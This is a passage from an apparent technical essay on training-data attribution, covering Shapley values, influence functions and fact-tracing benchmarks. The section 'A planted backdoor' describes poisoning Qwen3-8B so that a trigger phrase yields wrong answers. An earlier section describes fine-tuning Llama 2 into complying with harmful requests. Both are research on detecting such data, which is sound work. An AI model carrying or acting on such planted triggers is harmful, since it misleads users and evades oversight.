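This is 1/2 with two copies and 1/512, or about 0.2 percentage points, with ten. The developer would have to train about 1,000 models to expect one trained without any copy.

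The Shapley value is a way to divide credit for a joint result. If the k copies are added to the training data one by one in random order, only the first changes the answer. Each copy has the same chance of being first, so each receives 1/k of the credit.

| Effect or credit for one copy | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out that copy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Include each copy by coin toss | 100% | 50% | 0.2% |
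| Shapley value | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Leave out every copy (effect of the group) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row also depends on the coin. If each copy has a probability q of being in a run, the difference is (1 − q)^(k−1). For one of ten copies, that comes to 7.5% if runs include a quarter of the data, as in the language-model experiments by Zhang and colleagues. It falls to 0.002% if runs include 70%, as in Feldman and Zhang's experiments with images. None of these figures is the copy's true influence, since each answers a question about a different mixture of corpora. The Shapley value is the average over all values of q from 0 to 1:

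$$\int_0^1(1-q)^{k-1}\,dq=\frac{1}{k}$$

The same problem appears in recent work on choosing training data. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a learner that needs one example from each of several groups of interchangeable examples. When every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out effect is zero, and an example's Shapley value is the value lost by missing its group divided by the group's size. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small artificial dataset. Only points alone in their cluster have a leave-one-out effect, and points in larger clusters have smaller Shapley values.

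Bai and Zhi argue that an example's value depends on which others the developer has already chosen, so a single score per example can't express it. If the examples fall into ten large groups of equal size, they all get the same score, and the top ten is effectively a random draw that covers about 6.5 groups on average. Choosing each example for what it adds to the previous ones covers all ten. In one of their experiments, selecting by Shapley value covered 6.0 of ten groups, while selecting by added coverage covered 9.7. Similarly, when someone looks for the causes of an output, the ten highest-scoring documents might all be copies of one page, while an independent source ranks lower.

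Tailor and colleagues therefore score a whole subset of training examples by how much the uncertainty about an output would increase if the developer withheld the subset from training. This seems right for copies, because the answer depended entirely on the ten copies together, and nobody has to decide how much each one contributed.

### What a fair share of the credit means

Someone who wants to pay the owners of the copies does have to decide. In general, let U(S) be the behaviour measure after training on a subset S of the N examples. The Shapley value of example z is

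$$\phi_z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus z}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup z)-U(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what z adds to a particular subset. The formula averages it over subsets of each size, and then over the sizes. As Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- An example that never changes anything gets nothing.
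- Examples that are interchangeable get equal shares.
- The shares add up to the total.
- If the measure is a sum of several measures, the shares are sums too.

Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, applies this rule to training data. An exact calculation would require training a model on every subset of the examples, which means more than 1,000 models for only ten examples. According to *Fast-DataShapley* (2025), the original method estimates the values by adding examples in random orders. It stops partway through an order once further examples add almost nothing, and counts the contributions of the remaining examples as zero.

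Even that takes far too much computation for a language model. Wang and colleagues also object that the method gives an example the same score for every model the training procedure might produce, though people often want to know about one particular model. Their version, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit for each training step as training runs. One step changes the model so little that an example's contribution is approximately the first-order effect that Li and colleagues wrote out. The example's score is the sum of these contributions over all steps. A more accurate version includes a second-order term, which reduces the scores of similar examples in the same batch. On GPT-2 small, the first-order version took hardly any longer than ordinary training.

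The two methods treat preemption differently. If copy A comes first and teaches the model the date, copy B barely changes the model, so In-Run Data Shapley gives A nearly all the credit. The retraining version gives each copy half, whichever came first. The in-run version reflects what happened in the actual run, as the contribution view requires. But if other documents later make the model forget the date, they receive negative scores while the page that taught it keeps its positive one, even though none of that page's effect may be left when the user asks the question.

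Wang and colleagues took a Wikipedia passage about a musician and measured how much each training passage contributed to a new story about a violinist. The Wikipedia passage ranked around 142nd of about 320,000, although it shared little wording with the story. From this they argue that copyright owners should receive royalties in such cases. That is a reasonable proposal about payment, but a high rank doesn't show that the passage contributed much, or that the story would have been different without it.

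A share of credit isn't a degree of causation either. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which. If each is equally likely to have them, each has a one-in-ten chance of having killed the prisoner. Each marksman's degree of blame, as Halpern and Hana Chockler define it, is then 1/10, though one of them is fully responsible for the death and the other nine aren't responsible at all. If all ten instead have live bullets and hit the prisoner together, each marksman's share is again 1/10, but all of them contributed. So a score of 10% for a page could mean that the page was one of ten joint causes, or that it had a one-in-ten chance of being the only cause.

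The size of the share also depends on the rule. Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(n + 1), where n is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one of the other six, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The Shapley value gives each voter 1/11. Both rules happen to give each of the ten copies 1/10.

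A website's Shapley share can change for reasons unrelated to how the model learned. If two websites each have one copy of the page, each gets half. If one of them posts eight more copies, it gets nine tenths. To prevent this, the payment scheme would have to count identical copies as one, but that rule is a judgment about fairness and doesn't follow from the formula. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) makes the general point that Shapley values measure marginal contributions and don't identify the causes of a particular event.

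A Shapley value does carry some causal information. If it isn't zero, adding the example to at least one subset of the data must make a difference. A zero is less informative, because an example that helps in some subsets and does equal harm in others also gets zero.

### From a rate to one answer

None of this removes Cartwright's worry about inferring a single cause from a frequency. In the experiment with 1,000 small models, 31% of those that trained on the page answered "1847", compared with 4% of the others. Suppose that a model from the first group gives the answer. How likely is it that the answer would have been different without the page? Pearl calls this the probability of necessity:

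$$PN=P(\text{no }Y\text{ without }X\mid X\text{ and }Y\text{ occurred})$$

To calculate it, imagine knowing how each run would have turned out both with the page and without it. There are four kinds of run:

| Kind of run | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Answers "1847" only with the page | a |
| Answers "1847" either way | b |
| Answers "1847" only without the page | d |
| Never answers "1847" | the rest |

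If a coin toss decides which runs include the page, both groups contain the same mixture apart from chance. The rate with the page is then p₁ = a + b, and the rate without it is p₀ = b + d. Among runs that trained on the page and gave the answer, the share that would not have given it without the page is a/(a + b).

The experiment doesn't reveal a, b and d separately, because each run either has the page or doesn't. The usual solution is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the page never prevents a run from answering "1847". Then d is zero, b equals p₀, and

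$$PN=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

If the page raises the rate of correct answers from 4% to 31%, the probability that a given correct answer would not have occurred without it is 27/31, or about 87%. If the page raises the rate from 4% to 6%, the probability is 2/6, or about 33%, so most of the correct answers would have occurred anyway, even though the rate rose by half. The probability exceeds one half only if the page more than doubles the rate. For the misprint "1874", whose rate rises from 0.1% to 20%, the probability is 99.5%.

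Random inclusion matters as much as monotonicity. In the example where a useless page tended to accompany the genealogy forum, models with the page gave the right date 27.4% of the time, and models without it did so 6.6% of the time. The formula would give a probability of 76% for this page, even though it had no effect.

Without monotonicity, the rates only set limits on the probability of necessity. In the first experiment, b could be anywhere from 0 to 4%, so the probability is between 87% and 100%. With rates of 6% and 4%, the range is 33% to 100%. If the two rates are equal, the range is 0 to 100%, because the page may have made no difference to any run, or it may have been necessary for every correct answer in its group while preventing an equal number of others.

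Monotonicity is plausible for a page that states the date, but not certain, because training on the page might lead a model to answer in a longer form, such as "in the late 1840s". For a document whose link to the answer is only thematic, nobody can tell in advance whether it makes the answer more or less likely.

The result is also only as specific as the class of runs used to calculate it. Suppose again that the page raises the rate from 1% to 40% where the corpus has no other source for the date, and from 95% to 96% where an encyclopedia article also gives it. The probability of necessity is 97.5% in the first class and about 1% in the second. Someone who doesn't know which kind of corpus a model was trained on would get a figure between these two, which would be inaccurate for both classes.

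Cartwright's doubt that a suitable class always exists applies here too. Philosophers often handle single cases in two steps. They first establish that Cs cause Es, then treat "this C caused this E" as an instance of that law. She replies with the example of a crash diet that a friend says never works. Cartwright has tried it often, taking care to exclude other explanations, and it always works for her. Single cases are easier to study in models than in people, because a developer can rerun a training procedure with the same seed, which isn't possible with a person on a diet.

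The probability of necessity still can't be used to answer Cartwright's original question, because it measures whether a cause was needed, and the trainee's shot wasn't. Similarly, if a corpus contains ten copies of a page, any one of which would have been enough to produce the output, the probability of necessity for each copy is zero.

### The seed and the draw

Whether the answer would have changed without the page depends partly on whether we keep the random number that picked it. Suppose the program gives each possible token a stretch of the scale from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, and outputs the token on whose stretch a random number falls. The stretch for "1847" runs from 0 to 0.60 with the page and from 0 to 0.55 without it. If we keep the same random number, the answer changes only when that number lies between 0.55 and 0.60, which is 8.3% of the cases in which the model gave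 "1847". If we draw a new number, the answer changes 45% of the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to the page.

The seed raises the same problem for the whole of training, where it can be worse because small changes early in a run may spread to all the weights. Suppose that models give Dunmarrow's date 4% of the time whether or not they are trained on the farm report that mentions 1847 sheep. Suppose too that removing any document reshuffles which seeds produce a lucky guess. Then 96% of the models that answered "1847" after training on the report would have answered something else without it. For those models, the report passes the but-for test and is an actual cause of the answer under the Halpern–Pearl definition. Yet it did no more to produce the right date than a document about tractors would have done.

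This seems to count against relying on a single counterfactual, however precisely specified. It is also a reason to keep some form of the two-step procedure that Cartwright distrusts. A change in one answer is much better evidence that a page was a cause if similar pages also change the rate.

To account for the randomness of training, Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the influence of an example as the difference between the distribution of possible models with the example and the distribution without it. One can measure this difference by comparing the average outputs, how widely the outputs spread, or the distributions as a whole. In a small regression problem, they found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

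A page could have this second kind of effect on the answers about Dunmarrow. Suppose that without the page, half of all models answer "1847" with 10% probability and the other half with 50%, and that with the page every model gives that answer with 30% probability. The overall rate is 30% either way, so the page fails Grünbaum's requirement if Y is the answer, but it has made the models more consistent with one another.

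Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that an attribution method should try to predict the distribution of outcomes across retrainings, not the outcome of a single one. In a large dataset, removing one example shifts that distribution so slightly that the difference between a run with the example and a run without it is mostly noise. Predicting the distribution is a sensible aim for claims about what a corpus tends to produce, but it doesn't help someone trying to explain one answer from one model, which is why Wang and colleagues tie their scores to a particular run. Unrolled differentiation, used in methods such as MAGIC, also follows a particular run and calculates how its final weights would change if one example counted slightly less.

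With a small model, one can test a particular run directly. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such an experiment with 1,024 passages of text. For each of 50 seeds, one model trained on all the passages and 50 more each trained with one passage omitted, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed start from the same weights and use the passages in the same order. The batch with the missing passage has seven passages instead of eight, so later batches are unchanged. The experiment averages over seeds to reduce noise, but comparing a full run with a same-seed run that omits a passage also shows what that particular model would have been like without it.

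A developer could adapt this design to a single answer by repeating the original run without the page, using the same random number to choose the token. Because removing any document might change the answer by chance, the developer should also repeat the run, say, 50 more times, each time leaving out a different irrelevant document. If the answer changes when the page is missing and in only one of the 50 other runs, the page very probably helped to produce it. If the answer changes in 48 of them, the change without the page is almost no evidence that the page contributed.

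## Whether attribution scores measure the difference they name

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document in its corpus, so a claim that a document influenced an output usually rests on a score computed from gradients, as with influence functions. If the history society's page gets the highest score for "1847", that score is a prediction that retraining without the page would affect this output more than retraining without any other scored document. How much to trust the prediction depends on how accurate the method has been when researchers did retrain.

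### Checking scores against retraining

The most direct check is to remove one example, retrain, and compare the change with the score. In a large dataset the change is usually too small to tell apart from the differences between seeds, so researchers often remove random groups instead. The standard measure for this is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

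1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each of which leaves out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the behaviour measure.
3. Predict the same quantity from the attribution scores, without training.
4. Rank the subsets by the predicted and by the true values, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

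Suppose a method gives five documents these scores for the log-probability of "1847": 0.6 for the history society's page, 0.3 for the genealogy forum, 0.2 for a gazetteer, 0.1 for a railway timetable and 0 for the farm report. A developer retrains five times, leaving out a different pair each time, and adds up the scores of each pair to predict the fall. The numbers are invented:

| Documents left out | Predicted fall | True fall | Predicted rank | True rank |
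|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and forum | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Page and timetable | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| Forum and gazetteer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gazetteer and timetable | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Timetable and farm report | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 |

With n subsets and a difference in rank of d for each, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24}=0.8$$

The score of 0.8 depends only on the order of the predictions, so it would have been the same if they had all been ten times too large. The method predicted less than half of the fall from removing the page and the forum together, presumably because each can partly replace the other.

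A low score can also come from random variation between training runs, even when the predictions are good. Suppose each retraining uses a new seed, and the standard deviation between seeds is three times that between subsets. Perfect predictions of each subset's average result would then have a correlation of only about 1/√10, or 0.32, with the individual results. Researchers can avoid this by averaging several runs for each subset or by using the same seed throughout.

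### Early doubts about deep networks

Influence functions are usually accurate for simple statistical models. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested them on neural networks by removing one training example at a time. To save computation, they resumed training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch.

The first experiment used a network small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the influence scores and the retraining results was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Making the network wider or deeper also lowered the correlation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 weights to 0.22 for ResNet-50, a far larger one. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both of the test images examined.

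The MNIST figures are rough because each comes from one test image and the 40 training images with the highest scores. With only 40 images, two unrelated rankings could easily have a correlation of 0.3 by chance. The pattern also wasn't uniform. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network called VGG13 reached a correlation of 0.63 with weight decay and 0.73 without it.

The ImageNet result may reflect the retraining more than the scores. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes over all the data, without removing anything, its loss on one of the test images changed by 0.679. They doubted that removing one image out of 1.2 million could change the loss enough to measure over this variation, and suggested testing groups of images.

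### A more local question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence scores and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because training from scratch can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the finished weights. The influence formula describes only what happens near the finished weights.
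- The proximity gap comes from damping, a small constant that people add to the Hessian so that they can invert it. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving the weights.
- The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop before training reaches a minimum. Further training would then change the model even if nobody removed anything.
- The linearization error comes from treating a curved response as a straight line.
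- The solver error comes from approximating the product with the inverse Hessian.

Only the last two are errors in the ordinary sense. The first three are differences between what influence functions estimate and what people usually want to know, and they accounted for most of the discrepancy in the neural networks Bae and colleagues tested.

They also defined the quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished weights θˢ and finds the new weights θ that minimise

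$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

In the first term, D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. If the loss is half the squared error, D is half the squared change in the prediction. The second term favours a higher loss on example z, with ε set to 1/N to represent removal. The third penalises moving the weights, in proportion to the damping λ. Together, the three terms describe how the finished model would change if someone made it fit z less well while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible.

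The model that learns the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 shows why this can be useful. Suppose training stops early, when the weight is 3 instead of 4. If the developer resumes training without the 10, the weight settles at 2.5, a fall of only 0.5. Resuming with the 10 would have raised the weight to 4, so including the 10 makes a difference of 1.5. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response function gives a fall of 1.75. This is much closer to 1.5 than the naive comparison's 0.5, which combines the effect of removing the 10 with the effect of training for longer.

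Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of retraining from scratch for five kinds of network trained on MNIST, and found rank correlations between −0.08 and 0.12. The same scores had rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function. The individual figures are imprecise because only 20 random images were removed per network, but the correlation with the response function was higher for all five.

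They propose the function as an alternative standard for judging influence scores, since people who want to find mislabelled examples don't need to predict retraining exactly. That is reasonable for debugging but less helpful for the claim that the page caused the answer, which is about what the model would have learned without the page in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues adopted the function for their study of large language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it instead of retraining to check estimates for groups. So a method can do very well in a published test even though nobody has shown that it predicts retraining.

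### Tests on language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with about 7 billion weights each, after fine-tuning them (training them further on a small dataset). In one test, 20 of the training examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. Llama 2 complied with 91% of new harmful requests after training on those 20 alone, and with less than 1% after training only on harmless examples, so the harmful examples as a group had clearly caused the change.

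For each of the model's harmful answers, the researchers then checked whether the training example that each method ranked first was also harmful. When half the training examples were harmful, three influence methods were right at least 92% of the time for Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, they were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time. A random choice would have been right about 8% of the time, so the worst scores favoured harmless examples, which noise alone would not explain.

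This test assumes that the most influential single example must be a harmful one. That is plausible, but nobody checked it by retraining the models without each example, and the assumption favors methods that look for similar texts. The researchers also trained new models on only the examples each method selected from three other datasets. In two of the three, examples selected by influence functions produced worse models than those selected by similarity. This is better evidence, but a good training set for a new model needn't consist of the examples that an existing model's answers depended on.

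The researchers blame the failures partly on damping. If the damping is large compared with the curvature of the loss, the inverse Hessian is almost a constant, and the influence formula reduces to the product of two gradients, like the formula for one training step. That would explain why methods with and without the Hessian often gave nearly the same results. Their other main argument, which is weaker, is that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights by about the same distance, although only the harmful fine-tuning made the model comply. But moves of the same length can differ in direction, which the influence formula takes into account.

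Ilyas and Engstrom avoid most of these approximations. Their method, MAGIC, treats a whole training run as one calculation and finds the exact derivative of the behaviour measure with respect to the weight of each example. It works backwards from the last training step. At each step, it calculates how the examples in that batch affected the final result and how the result depended on the model's state before that step.

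MAGIC was compared with two older methods, TRAK, which stores a compressed version of each example's gradient, and the approximation to the Hessian that Grosse and colleagues used. When a random 1% of CIFAR-10 was left out, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, against 0.25 for the older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions for the test, MAGIC scored 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing.

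This is impressive, but the comparison probably overstates MAGIC's advantage somewhat. Every run used the same seed, and MAGIC predicts the outcome of that particular run. The older methods predict an average over seeds, so the test partly scores them on something they don't predict. That can't explain the whole gap, since their predictions also had the wrong order of magnitude.

MAGIC also requires that small changes in an example's weight have smooth effects, which they don't in many standard training procedures. One remedy is to train the model for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

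MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each output explained. If the history society only wants to know whether its own page affected one answer, retraining once without the page would take less compute and be more direct. MAGIC makes more sense for someone who wants to rank all the documents by their effect on one output.

### Three choices behind every score

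When two methods rank the same documents differently, a natural conclusion is that at least one of them is inaccurate. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't follow, because influence isn't defined until someone has chosen three things:

1. the behaviour measure B, such as the loss or the log-probability of an answer;
2. the intervention on the example, such as removing it or giving it more weight;
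3. the training process that turns the intervention into a new model, such as one further step, or retraining from scratch.

Given these choices, the influence of example k on the output for a query q is

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\big[B(q;\theta_k)-B(q;\theta_D)\big]$$

where θ_D is the original model and θ_k is the one that results from the intervention. The average is over any randomness in training. Leave-one-out combines removal with retraining, while influence functions and the one-step formula both add a little weight but differ in the training process.

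To tell whether scores disagree because they answer different questions or because some are wrong, Li and colleagues used a model for which they could calculate the effects accurately. They trained a simple classifier, whose loss has only one minimum, on 20,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. Then they changed one of the three choices at a time and compared the resulting rankings of 1,000 training examples. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

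| What changed | Comparison | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measure | Loss and log-odds of the correct label | 1.000 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and lead over the next-best label | 0.747 |
| Behaviour measure | Loss and raw score of the label | 0.408 |
| Intervention | Removal and a tiny extra weight | 0.980 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight 10,000 times larger | 0.771 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 |
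| Training process | One step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 |

A τ of 0.043 means that the one-step and influence-function rankings agree on about 52% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If damping reduces the influence formula to a product of gradients in large models, people who think they are using influence functions may be getting something close to the one-step ranking instead.

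The agreement in the first row is perfect because the log-odds always rise when the loss falls, so both measures rank any two models the same way. Li and colleagues prove this for any two measures that rise and fall together, but their proof compares single models, and the rankings can differ when the measures are averaged over seeds. Suppose that without document A, half of all models give "1847" a probability of 10% and the other half 50%, while without document B every model gives it 28%. The average probability is lower without B (28% against 30%), but the average log-probability is lower without A (−1.50 against −1.27), so which document appears to matter more depends on the measure.

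Approximation error is a separate problem, and Li and colleagues measured it by keeping all three choices fixed. The formulas assume a very small change, so they ranked the examples less accurately as the step or the extra weight got larger.

A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 gave results similar to the simple classifier's for the behaviour measure and the training process, with a τ of 0.058 between the one-step and inverse-Hessian rankings. But removing an example and giving it extra weight, which had largely agreed for the simple classifier, now gave almost unrelated rankings. They disagreed about whether an example helped or harmed in roughly nine cases out of ten, far more often than chance. The non-convergence gap is a likely explanation. If the network hadn't finished training, both interventions mainly let it train for longer, which moved the results in the same direction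 when they should have moved in opposite directions.

Suppose one method ranks the history society's page first for "1847" and another ranks the genealogy forum first. If the methods share all three choices, at least one is wrong, and retraining could show which. If they don't, both may be right. Training the current model once more on the forum might raise the probability of "1847" most, while removing the page from the corpus might lower it most. Anyone whose method fails a test can therefore say that it was measuring a different effect, but this defence is credible only if they specified that effect before the test.

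### A planted backdoor

The experiments on large language models lack such an exact reference, because retraining without each example would take too much compute. Li and colleagues could still check the effects of groups of examples, however, because they had planted a backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions. In 500 of these, the phrases "Review Set" and "calibration protocol" appeared together, and the answer was wrong. In another 500, "calibration protocol" appeared with "Practice Set", and the answer was right. The second group makes the test harder, since a method can't find the poisoned examples just by looking for "calibration protocol".

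They then removed the 500 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The results are averages over three seeds:

| Method and behaviour measure | Share of poisoned examples removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| TRAK, score of the answer | 19.5% | 81.1% |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 11.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
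| TracIn, lead of the answer | 74.7% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, score of the answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| Removal of all the poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn adds up the one-step effects of each example at several versions of the model saved during training. When its behaviour measure was the score of the answer, it did almost as well as someone who knew which examples the researchers had poisoned, but when the measure was the loss on the explanation, it was about as useful as a random choice. No behaviour measure worked well when Li and colleagues applied the methods to questions without the trigger, or to the correct answer instead of the poisoned one.

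TracIn and TRAK both did badly when the behaviour measure was the loss on the explanation, but only TracIn did well when it was the score of the answer, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the difference between them. The one-step formula applied only to the finished model also did badly with the answer score, probably because the model had learned the poisoned answers by the end of training and the gradients of the examples that taught it had become small. TracIn also uses gradients from earlier in training, when those examples still had a strong effect. But without exact effects for single examples, it is hard to say whether TRAK estimated its target badly or accurately estimated an unsuitable target.

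TracIn also did well at finding the poisoned examples for Gemma-2-9B. It was less successful with Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked on only 49% of the relevant prompts. All these tests involve fine-tuning on small datasets, so they are weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens.

### Whether poor scores can still be good for groups

Defenders of attribution scores often argue that a score can be unreliable for one document and still useful for a group. Koh and colleagues found that predicted and actual group effects correlated well even when the predicted effects were the wrong size.

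Adding up attribution scores can give a good estimate of a group's total effect even when each score is very noisy, provided the errors are independent. Suppose each of 10,000 documents on the same theme has a true effect of 1, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5. A single score is nearly useless. But the total effect is 10,000, and the error in the sum has a standard deviation of only 5 × √10,000, or 500, so the estimate of the group's effect is probably within about 10% of the truth.

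The argument doesn't work for random groups, though. Random groups differ only in which documents they happen to contain, and these differences grow with group size no faster than the errors do. If effects simply add up, the correlation between predicted and true effects is about the same for random groups as for single documents. MAGIC's score of 0.96 is therefore fairly good evidence that its scores for single examples are accurate too, at least for those with large effects. By the same reasoning, the older methods' score of 0.25 is evidence against their scores for single examples, but these methods might still do better on a group whose members all affect the output in the same direction.

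Errors also have to be independent to cancel out. An unsuitable behaviour measure can push a whole group's scores in the same wrong direction, and adding them up won't remove that error. In the backdoor experiment, poor rankings produced useless groups. TRAK's top 500 contained about twice as many poisoned examples as a random selection, but removing those 500 had no visible effect on the attack.

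The same experiment shows that effects don't always add up. Removing all the poisoned examples lowered the attack's success by about 76 points. If each had contributed equally, removing 19.5% of them would have lowered it from 81% to 66%, and removing 74.7% would have lowered it to 24%. The actual results were 81% and 5%. It seems that about 400 poisoned examples were as good as 500, while about 125 were not enough to teach the backdoor at all. A sum of fixed scores can't represent a threshold like this. (Removing about half gave erratic results, with a standard deviation of 35 points between seeds, perhaps because some runs crossed the threshold and others didn't.)

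Removing a large group also moves the model further from the point where the formulas are accurate. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples, and MAGIC's predictions were worse when Ilyas and Engstrom left out 20% of the data than when they left out 1%.

Small groups have the opposite problem, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled pictures. One method's top 450 of the 45,000 pictures were almost all mislabelled, so removing them should have improved accuracy, but accuracy after retraining fell by 1.6 percentage points. Removing 450 random pictures lowered it by 2.6 points, more than removing 4,500 random ones did. The removals can't sensibly explain these results, so the differences between training runs were probably much larger than the removals' effects. A group therefore has to be large enough for retraining to reveal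 its effect, but a group that large may be too large for a formula that assumes a small change.

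## Whether resemblance tracks influence

A similarity search takes much less compute than a gradient-based score because it compares texts without running the model that produced the output. If the most similar documents were usually also the most influential, people could use the search and accept a few mistakes. Researchers have tested this by checking how the similar documents affect a model. They have also found training data that strongly changed a model's answers without resembling them.

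### Tracing facts to passages

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fact-tracing benchmark that later methods used. For each fact that a small language model had learned from fine-tuning on Wikipedia abstracts, a method had to rank a few hundred sentences, some of which stated the fact. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all facts of 1/r, where r is the position of the highest-ranked sentence that states the fact.

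BM25 scored highest, at 0.78. It is a search formula from the 1990s that counts the words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. TracIn scored 0.62 at best, and a comparison of the model's internal representations scored 0.64. A baseline that accepted any sentence containing the right answer scored 0.15.

So a method that never used the model beat the methods that did, at least on a benchmark that assumes a model learns a fact from sentences that state it. Akyürek and colleagues knew that this assumption could fail, since a model might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu.

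*TRAK* describes a direct test of the assumption on the same benchmark. The researchers took 50 facts that a model had learned, removed some of the abstracts, and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% when they removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked highest, but by only 12% when they removed the abstracts that state the facts, and by 10% when they removed those that BM25 ranked highest.

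The model could apparently learn most of these facts in other ways. It might combine "The largest pyramid is in Giza" with "Giza is a city in Egypt", or learn from "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" how to name people from Korea. So someone who searched for abstracts that state the facts couldn't conclude that the model needed them. The model may still have learned the facts from those abstracts, even if it would otherwise have learned them from others, as in the example of the trainee assassin.

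### Two tests on a larger model

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with a model of 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training corpus. Their method, TrackStar, compares the gradient of a passage with the gradient of the fact after several corrections, one of which scales all gradients to the same length. Without this scaling, long and irrelevant passages tend to rank highest because their gradients are large.

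They tested each method in two ways on 5,415 facts. First, another language model judged whether the passages the method found state the fact. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on each of the method's top ten passages separately, and averaged the rise in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Rise in probability after one step |
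|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| Gradients without scaling | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

BM25 was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the fact's probability two and a half times as much. The same thing happened with a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. Sentences labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by 0.52 points, BM25's choices by 0.41 and TrackStar's by 0.90.

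Resemblance is still of some use as a guide to influence. The passages BM25 retrieved had about twenty times the effect of those in the bottom row, which were mostly irrelevant.

The second test also has a weakness, because it measures how a passage would change the finished model, which isn't necessarily how it changed the model during training. Another training step on a passage the model has already learned from will have little effect, so the test can underrate the passages that mattered most. TrackStar also uses gradients from the finished model, so the test probably favours it. The retraining experiment in *TRAK* doesn't have this problem and gives a similar result, but for a much smaller model.

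Many of TrackStar's top passages didn't state the fact. They were of several kinds:

- **A shared name.** For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may simply have guessed an Ethiopian city from an Ethiopian name.
- **The same kind of fact.** For the Munich Symphony Orchestra's country of origin, it was a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.
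- **A step in an inference.** For a Dutch writer's native language, it was a passage that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam.
- **The answer, over and over.** When the model wrongly classified the word "Présent" as English, one of the top passages was a web page that kept repeating that an entry was "only available in English".
- **Nothing obvious.** For Cadillac's origins in Detroit, it was an advertisement for a podcast about comics and nineties nostalgia.

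The podcast is probably noise, but the other kinds of passage are plausible influences, and a search for the fact itself would miss most of them. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names.

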